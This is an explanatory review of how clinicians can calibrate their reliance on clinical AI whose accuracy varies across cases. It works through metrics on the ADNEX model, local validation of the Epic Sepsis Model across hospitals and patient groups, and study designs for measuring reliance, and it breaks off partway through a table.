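# Calibrating clinician reliance on AI whose competence is uneven across cases

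## What it means to rely on an AI in the right cases

Calibrated reliance on a clinical artificial intelligence (AI) system means following its output only in the cases where doing so improves the decision. Clinicians have to judge which cases those are whenever they make the final decision. A ward doctor sees a risk score for sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection, and has to decide whether to start antibiotics. A radiologist sees a box that software has drawn around part of a mammogram. A dermatologist describes a case to a large language model (an AI trained on text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) and reads the diagnosis it returns. None of them knows at that moment whether the output is right. The system's average accuracy is of limited help, because the same system can be much better on some patients than on others.

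### Following too much and following too little

Overreliance is following AI output that is wrong, as when a doctor sends home a patient with early sepsis because the AI risk score was low. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right, as when the doctor dismisses a high score and the patient does have sepsis. Overreliance can persist even when the AI helps overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again with a language model's answer in view. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers becoming right and 23 right answers becoming wrong.

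Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It leads to errors of commission, such as stopping a safe drug because of a false warning, and to errors of omission, such as missing a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

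Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as reliance. For example, a clinician might already have settled on the wrong diagnosis when the AI offers the same one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Ten took the traditional view, which would count this as overreliance because the clinician's final answer matches the AI's wrong one. Another ten looked only at cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed, since agreement may otherwise be coincidence. The broad definition is good enough for most purposes, but the narrow one matters when someone wants to know what the AI changed.

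### Trust that varies with the case

The terms for describing reliance come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (overreliance) and disuse (neglect). They used a fourth term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a task without regard to the effect on the people who must work with the result. They commonly traced disuse to false alarms, which are often frequent because designers set an alarm's trigger without considering how rare the condition is. Medicine has examples of both disuse and misuse. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites the many medication warnings that clinicians override, and the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose software faults caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily.

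Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A nurse may trust an AI's score but have no time to open it, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure what people do. Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), found that 57 of 140 studies on clinicians and AI measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-report and only 6 used a measure that tied trust to whether the AI was right.

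Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. But trust that matches a system's overall accuracy can still be wrong for individual patients, because a clinician may trust the system equally on easy and hard cases. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor when, as with this clinician, trust hardly changes even though the system's capability varies widely.

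Specificity, in their scheme, is the degree to which a person's trust is tied to a particular function or situation. A radiologist with high functional specificity might trust a program to detect fractures but doubt its detection of lung nodules, while one with low functional specificity has a single opinion of the whole program. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes over time and between situations. A doctor might give a sepsis score little weight in the first hour of a stay, when the record is nearly empty, and more once the laboratory results are in.

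### What the usual performance figures leave out

Most of the figures that accompany a clinical model are averages. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies 32 such measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a 10% cut-off, the model flagged 578 of the 894.

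Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of the 434 women with cancer (95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460 women (64%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 414 of 578 women (72%). PPV is the measure closest to the clinician's position, since the clinician sees the flag but not the outcome. It also depends heavily on how common the condition is. Nearly half of these women had cancer. If only 5% had, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 12%.

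AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91, so in about nine pairs out of ten the woman with cancer had the higher score. AUROC measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the cut-off for advanced surgery.

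A calibrated probability matches the observed frequency, so about 70% of the women given a 70% chance of cancer should have it. ADNEX fell short in these data, with 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. A model may also be calibrated on average but overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in another. Van Calster and colleagues regard calibration for every combination of patient characteristics as practically unachievable, so clinicians can expect some unevenness in any model.

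### The reliance rule

Suppose an AI is right on 97% of the common cases, which make up 80% of the total, and on 62% of the uncommon cases, which make up the other 20%. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62%, or 90%. A clinician working alone is right on 80% of each kind.

Per 1,000 patients, a clinician who always follows the AI is right 900 times, and one who never follows it is right 800 times. However, 76 of the AI's 100 errors fall among the 200 uncommon cases. A clinician who follows the AI only in the common cases is right in 776 of those and 160 of the uncommon ones, for a total of 936, or 93.6%.

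Whether to rely on the AI for a given kind of case depends on whether it is more accurate than the clinician on those cases. The AI's accuracy alone, whether overall or on the hard cases, is not enough to decide this. If the clinician were right on only 55% of the uncommon cases, an AI that was right on 62% would be worth following there too, despite its low accuracy.

Which cases the clinician picks also matters. Suppose the clinician still follows the AI in 80% of cases but chooses them without regard to kind. Accuracy drops to 88%, below the 90% the AI achieves alone. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this sort of loss discrimination loss, the loss from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is better from cases where the human is. Their formal measure counts only cases where the two disagree. They keep this loss separate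 from the loss due to following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Their baseline is the better of always following the AI and always following the human, which is 90% in the example. Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who picks the better of the two case by case. Knowing only the kind of case, that decision-maker would reach 93.6%.

Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. No clinician can do that on purpose. A clinician who follows the AI on the 800 common cases will still accept 24 wrong answers. Under the usual definition, each is overreliance, even though following the AI was the better choice given what the clinician could know at the time. It is fairer to judge a clinician's way of relying on the AI by its expected results than by single outcomes.

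### When one error is worse than the other

In medicine, a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. The decision threshold, the probability of disease above which a clinician treats, reflects how much more. Let p be the probability of disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed H/B. A 10% threshold means odds of 1 to 9, so a clinician who adopts it judges a missed cancer to be nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not below, which means he judges a missed cancer to be four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

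The same weights can be used to calculate a model's net benefit, which is true positives per patient minus false positives per patient multiplied by the threshold odds. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, this is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would score 0.43. ADNEX does only slightly better, despite its AUROC of 0.91, because misses are weighted so heavily and cancer is so common in this group.

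The reliance rule can reverse when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that 40 of the patients in the 200 uncommon cases have the disease. The AI misses 2 of them and wrongly flags 74 healthy patients, for a total of 76 errors and an accuracy of 62%. The clinician misses 16 and wrongly flags 24, for a total of 40 errors and an accuracy of 80%. The table shows the total harm from each one's errors, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

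| Harm of one missed case, in false alarms | Matching threshold | Harm if the AI decides | Harm if the clinician decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 76 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 77 | 48 |
| 4 | 20% | 82 | 88 |
| 9 | 10% | 92 | 168 |

Once a missed case counts for more than about 3.6 false alarms, the less accurate AI is the better guide. The clinician and the AI still have to be compared on this kind of case, but by expected harm, which requires knowing the kinds of error each makes. There is also no single correct weight for a missed case. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ADNEX between 5% and 40%, and the advantage in the table switches from one side to the other within that range.

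### How a clinician could know the kind of case

The 93.6% figure holds only if the clinician recognises every uncommon case and never mistakes a common one for an uncommon one. Recognising an uncommon case raises expected accuracy on it by 18 percentage points (from 62% to 80%), while misjudging a common case lowers it by 17 (from 97% to 80%). Because common cases are four times as numerous, even a low rate of misjudging them cancels much of the gain. A clinician who spots 70% of the uncommon cases and wrongly doubts the AI in 10% of the common ones reaches about 91.2% accuracy, which is about a third of the possible gain over always following the AI. A clinician who spots every uncommon case but also overrides the AI in more than about 26% of the common ones would be less accurate than one who always follows it.

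Clinicians could learn where the model is weak, either from someone who has identified its weaknesses or from their own experience. They might learn, for example, that a sepsis score is unreliable after surgery. This works only for weaknesses that a person can describe and recognise at the bedside, and the knowledge goes out of date when the model changes. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues included, 14 proposed training or onboarding to help clinicians understand a system's capabilities and failure modes.

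Clinicians have less to remember when a signal is shown with the prediction. The signal might be a probability, a confidence label or a warning that the patient is unlike those in the training data, and it can mark cases that nobody could have described beforehand. It helps only if it tracks the AI's errors and the clinician reads it correctly. The cited sources in the dermatology experiment worked as a signal of this sort, but they could mislead. Chanda and colleagues report that when physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

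The system can also withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong and leave the case to the clinician. If it withheld output on exactly the 200 uncommon cases, a clinician who followed all the output it did show would reach 93.6% without having to judge the AI. But if it withholds output on too many common cases, the benefit of its strength on those cases is lost, just as it is when a clinician wrongly doubts the AI. The clinician also must not take a missing output as reassurance. A ward doctor who is used to seeing high scores for sick patients could easily mistake a missing score for a low one.

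## Finding the patients for whom the model is weak

A vendor's figures rarely show where a model is weak, because they come from other hospitals. To find out, a hospital has to test the model on its own patients, a step called local validation.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example. Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic health records, built it to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 and update that score every 15 to 20 minutes. Clinicians get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

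### Two versions of one model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and PPV was 12%, so the model missed two in three patients with sepsis and about seven in eight alerts were false. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined that study with two later ones and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65.

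Epic objected to the choice of threshold. In a statement in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses better. That would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63.

The pooled figure hides large differences between hospitals. In one study that Patel and colleagues include, covering nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other conditions.

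Version 2 followed in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), and a hospital can retrain it on its own records, which Epic calls localisation. Epic told TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that Patel and colleagues had mostly reviewed studies of its first-generation models. That is true, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 on version 2.

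### Running the model in silent mode

In silent mode, the model scores live patients but clinicians do not see the scores. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends using this period to measure AUROC, calibration, net benefit, sensitivity, PPV and the expected number of alerts, overall and in subgroups.

The scores stay hidden because alerts change the data. Under the definition most researchers use, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction count as correct. An alert can also lead to treatment that prevents organ failure, and the useful warning then counts as a false alarm.

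Wong and colleagues could not avoid this problem because their four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts from version 1. They switched the alerts to version 2 and kept version 1 running silently. Sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. Both versions ran on the same patients, and version 2 had the higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

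Two other teams did test version 2 silently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) ran a localised copy for five and a half months across nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They left the model unchanged and checked its performance week by week for drift. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026) ran the standard, non-localised copy for two and a half months at three hospitals near Boston.

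There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found wide variation in how teams conduct these trials and what they measure. A silent trial also cannot show whether clinicians would act on the alerts or whether patients would do better.

### Fixing the definition of sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so the validation team has to write a rule that a computer can apply to the records. Three rules are common in the United States. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, requires suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and worsening organ function. SEP-1, which the government uses for hospital quality reporting, combines signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health surveillance, requires organ dysfunction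 and sustained antibiotic treatment.

Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same 198,494 encounters and the same scores. The PPV and warning time in the table are for alert thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
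| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts are right more often under Sepsis-3, largely because more than twice as many patients count as having sepsis under that definition. A team that picked its definition after seeing these results could largely choose which result to report. The team should choose the definition before seeing the results, and it should match the patients the hospital wants clinicians to treat.

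Studies that use the same named definition of sepsis can still apply it differently. Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both used Sepsis-3, but the first team measured organ function with the full SOFA score and the second with qSOFA, a short bedside version. The 2021 dispute over version 1 was also partly about definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

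Definitions also leave out some patients. Sepsis-3 cannot count anyone whose sepsis went untreated, because that patient has no culture or antibiotic order. If the model and the clinicians both missed a patient, that patient appears in the validation data as a correct negative.

Exclusions have a similar effect. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2 scores from the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, the reported sensitivity of 60% covers only the remaining 70% of cases. Counting the excluded patients as misses would lower it to about 42%. Clinicians could easily learn that the score means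 little before the first blood count, but the headline figures leave out this weakness.

### Counting stays or counting scores

A patient who stays for several days receives hundreds of scores. The team has to decide whether to judge the model once per stay or once per score, and the choice can turn a good result into a poor one.

Tuttle and colleagues did both with the same 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. For the patient-level analysis, they took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score over the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

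For the prediction-level analysis, they started two hours after admission and moved forward an hour at a time. At each step they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. Averaged over the stay, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

Much of the gap comes from how the patient-level method selects scores. A man who develops sepsis on his sixth day might have scores that cross the threshold on days one, two and four, and again three hours before onset. The patient-level method keeps only the last crossing and records a success, so the three earlier false alarms aren't counted. A woman without sepsis who goes home after five hours has only those five hours in which to set off a false alarm. In these data the median stay was 4.7 hours without sepsis and 6.8 days with it, so short stays made the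 model look more specific than it would seem to a ward doctor.

Clinicians can't pick the right score with hindsight, so the prediction-level figure better reflects what they experience when they receive an alert. But 0.62 is unusually low. Dutta and colleagues found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four. Localisation may explain part of the difference, but the method probably explains more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. Pooling all the hours instead raises the AUROC, because the model gives higher scores to new arrivals, who are also the patients most likely to develop sepsis soon.

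The time window matters just as much. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 in two county emergency departments in Houston. For the same alerts, sensitivity rose from 14.7% to 41.5% and PPV from 7.6% to 31.4% when they counted sepsis at any time in the encounter instead of only within six hours of an alert.

Which figure to use depends on what the alert is for. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now needs to know how often sepsis follows within hours. At the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, staff would need to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. A team that wants to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay can use the longer window, which lowers the number of alerts per sepsis patient to between 4 and 8. Muting repeat alerts also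 changes these figures.

### Splitting the results by hospital and unit

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters and fine-tuned version 2 of the model at every site beforehand. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score at each site at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
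| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases starting in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more sepsis, or get many more alerts, than it expected, even with a localised model. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of any site but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

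The model did better at the two sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon are tertiary centres, which take the most complex patients, and more of their cases began later in the stay. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern inside one health system. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal blood pressure and laboratory results, so those signs are less useful for telling which patients are developing sepsis.

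The mix of patients can also inflate an overall figure. About 68% of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the model's apparent skill lies in ranking people who need admission above people who can go home, which doctors rarely need help with. The best-balanced threshold rose from 9 overall to 18 for these admissions, and even at 18, more than a third of them would have triggered an alert.

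*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* gives another reason to look at units separately. In one hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance depends partly on how many patients each unit has, so these figures may overstate the difference between units. Still, lactate was the only variable that worked in all nine services.

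Variation this large may not be inevitable. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch model at four outside sites and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. However, all four sites were emergency departments, the setting where Epic's model does best.

### Splitting the results by patient group

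Tuttle and colleagues broke down their patient-level results by age, using the same threshold of 25 for everyone.

| | Under 34 | 34 to 69 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 |
| With sepsis | 54 (0.7%) | 445 (2.7%) | 550 (7.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| PPV | 23% | 16% | 14% |
| Unflagged patients who had sepsis | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

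Which group the model is weakest for depends on the measure. The oldest patients have the lowest AUROC and the most false alarms, about 2,300 compared with roughly 60 in the youngest group. But sensitivity is lowest in the youngest group, where the model missed 35 of the 54 patients with sepsis.

These results are compatible. The model had a high AUROC in young patients because it ranked them well, but it gave most of them low scores, so even those with sepsis often stayed below 25. Older patients scored higher whether or not they had sepsis. A lower threshold for young patients would catch more sepsis but also cause more false alarms. Changing the threshold won't fix the problem in older patients, because the model ranks them less accurately.

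In the bottom row, a missing alert looks most reassuring in the young only because so few of them have sepsis to begin with. Suppose a doctor has examined a young patient and puts the chance of sepsis at 20%. If the sensitivity and specificity in the table hold for such patients, the absence of an alert lowers that chance only to about 14%, while an alert raises it above 90%. For a patient over 69 with the same starting chance, no alert lowers it to about 11% and an alert raises it to about 34%. A doctor told only that the model is "less accurate" for one age group would not know this. For young patients, it is sensible to take an alert very seriously and give little weight to its absence.

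Results by sex and race were more even. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 for both men and women, and sensitivities between 57% and 63% across racial groups. In the audit by Wong and colleagues, performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and age, sex, race and ethnicity had no clear further effect. Both audits used a definition of sepsis that depends on treatment. If clinicians overlooked sepsis more often in one group, those patients would not be counted as cases, and the model would look better for that group than it is.

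### How far subgroup results can be trusted

Even a group of thousands of patients can give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. The estimate for the youngest patients is based on only 54 cases of sepsis, of which the model caught 19. That is a sensitivity of 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 49%, which is enough to show that sensitivity is lower than in the oldest group, but not how much lower. To estimate sensitivity in the youngest group to within 10 percentage points either way, a team would need about 100 cases. Because 0.7% of young patients have sepsis, that would require some 14,000 hospitalisations, or between four and five months of data from these three hospitals.

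When a group has very few cases, a performance estimate can look precise and still be meaningless. Dutta and colleagues' data included 1,397 obstetric admissions, only one with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.80 under Sepsis-3 and 0.04 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, each with a narrow confidence interval. With one case, the AUROC is the share of other patients who scored lower than that patient. The interval is narrow because there are many other patients, and it carries no information about how the model would do with the next obstetric patient who develops sepsis.

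Testing many groups can also turn up differences that are due to chance. If a model works equally well in 20 separate groups and a team tests each one at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ. The team can limit this by choosing a few groups in advance, for clinical reasons, and by checking any unexpected difference in later patients before telling clinicians. Combining characteristics soon leaves too few cases in each group. Three age bands, three types of unit and two sexes make 18 groups, so the 1,049 sepsis cases in the Boston data would average 58 per group.

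Some weak spots will not show up however large the sample is, because a team can only split its results by something in the record. Version 2 uses structured data such as vital signs, laboratory values and diagnoses, whereas a nurse's remark that a patient seems confused may appear only in a free-text note. If the model does badly for patients whose main warning sign is in the notes, those patients will be scattered across every age group and ward, and the team will not be able to pick them out in any table.

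### Comparing the model's timing with the clinician's

A correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the model's performance three times, using fewer of its scores each time.

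| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than chance. One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its score reflected what the doctor already thought. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the answer it is supposed to predict.

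Leakage is probably only part of the explanation. Less information is available early in a stay. The median number of orders on record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Their method may also have somewhat understated performance, because it used the highest score from the whole stay for patients who never received one of these orders, but only the often short period before the first order for sepsis patients.

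Version 2's performance drops less. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90, only slightly below the original range. Among the patients the model caught, its median lead over clinicians was 7.1 hours in Michigan, 3.4 in Oregon, 3.2 at MetroHealth and 1.4 at Emory. Michigan had the longest lead but the lowest AUROC of the four, so the ranking of hospitals depends on the measure. The medians exclude the 40% of sepsis patients who did not reach the threshold in time and so got no warning.

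Dutta and colleagues also report that accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they removed scores from after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they defined Sepsis-3 onset as the time of the culture or antibiotics, so there were few scores left to remove. When they used the first lactate order as the cut-off instead, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

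An order is also only a rough sign of what a clinician thinks, because a doctor may suspect sepsis for some time before ordering anything, or may order a lactate test as routine. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes drawn from eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians may think of sepsis sooner when reading a written case than when working on a busy ward. But if the figure is even roughly right, an attentive doctor may already suspect sepsis when an alert arrives two hours before the formal onset, which is the median warning time that Tuttle and colleagues found.

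## Measuring how clinicians respond when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Local validation can show a hospital where its model is weak, but not what clinicians do with the output in those cases. A doctor who sees a low sepsis score for a young patient might order a lactate test anyway or send the patient home. To find out, the hospital has to give clinicians cases where it already knows whether the AI is right, and record how the AI's output changes their decisions.

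### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

Suppose clinicians answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, in 100 cases. They answer alone first, then see the AI's answer and can change their own. In 58 cases the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer are both right. In 12 only the clinician is right, in 20 only the AI is right, and in 10 both are wrong. The clinicians' initial accuracy is therefore 70%, and the AI's is 78%. The clinicians then switch to the AI's answer in 9 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right and in 4 of the 12 where only they were right, which raises their accuracy to 75%.

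The clinicians' final answers match the AI's in 81 cases, but 68 of those answers matched before the clinicians had seen the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a simple count of accepted answers cannot separate reliance from this kind of prior agreement. Only the 13 switches show any influence, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether they were correct. With the same 81% agreement, accuracy would have been 83% if all 13 had come from the cases where only the AI was right, and 59% if 12 of the 13 had been mistaken.

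Questionnaires about trust predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Trust can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked 199 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. When the AI was right, people who also saw explanations corrected 39% of their wrong answers, while those who saw no explanations corrected 30%. Yet average trust was almost the same in the two groups (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale).

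Even if a questionnaire perfectly predicted how often a clinician follows the AI, it would not show in which cases. Strong and colleagues found that 28 of the 57 studies measuring trust reported an increase, and they warn against reading such increases as evidence of calibrated reliance.

### Designing a test

To measure calibration, a study needs to record the clinician's answer before they see the AI's advice. Otherwise, researchers can't distinguish clinicians whom the AI misled from those who would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues borrow this step from research on human advisers, in which a "judge" decides, hears advice and then decides again. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed used this kind of sequence.

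Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's makes clinicians think first, but it may also make them more attached to what they wrote. If they will see the AI's output first in real use, the test may therefore underestimate how often they follow it. A study can avoid this by having the same clinicians read each case twice, several weeks apart, once with the AI and once without, or by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without it. Both designs measure the average effect of right and wrong advice, but a random comparison between clinicians can't identify which individual decisions the AI changed.

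The test also needs cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and the best source is the model's record on past patients. A hospital that has run a sepsis model in silent mode could take real charts, remove everything entered after the model gave a score, and ask doctors whether they would start a sepsis work-up. The doctors would then see the score and answer again. The set should include patients with sepsis whom the model did not flag, because otherwise the only errors in the test would be false alarms.

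Invented errors are easier to produce but may not resemble real ones. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which don't. When errors are purely random, the best policy is to follow whichever of the clinician and the AI is more accurate on average. A test with randomly placed errors therefore gives clinicians little chance to show that they know when to doubt the AI. Placing errors on easy cases creates the opposite problem, because almost any doctor would catch them.

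Keeping the error rate realistic is hard when the AI is good. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). At that rate, a pathologist who read 50 test cases would see about one wrong answer. Most researchers therefore include more errors than clinicians would normally see. That gives more precise results, but clinicians who notice frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be in practice. A hospital with enough volunteers could run the test at two error rates and see whether behaviour changes. Strong and colleagues recommend measuring reliance under varying error rates and time pressure for similar reasons.

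Even a large test yields few cases that show whether clinicians resist wrong advice. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the physician was right at first and the language model was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions. Physicians resisted the wrong advice in an estimated 65% of those cases, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval ran from 51% to 78%.

### Two rates instead of one

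Schemmer and colleagues use two rates, both of which leave out cases where the clinician's first answer matched the AI's. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and a right AI answer in which the clinician ends up with the right answer. In the 100-case example it is 9/20, or 45%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and a wrong AI answer in which the clinician keeps the right answer. Here it is 8/12, or 67%. A low RAIR means underreliance on the AI, and a low RSR means overreliance.

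The table compares the clinicians in the example with four other ways of responding to the same 100 cases.

| Response to the AI | Good switches (of 20) | Bad switches (of 12) | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 70% |
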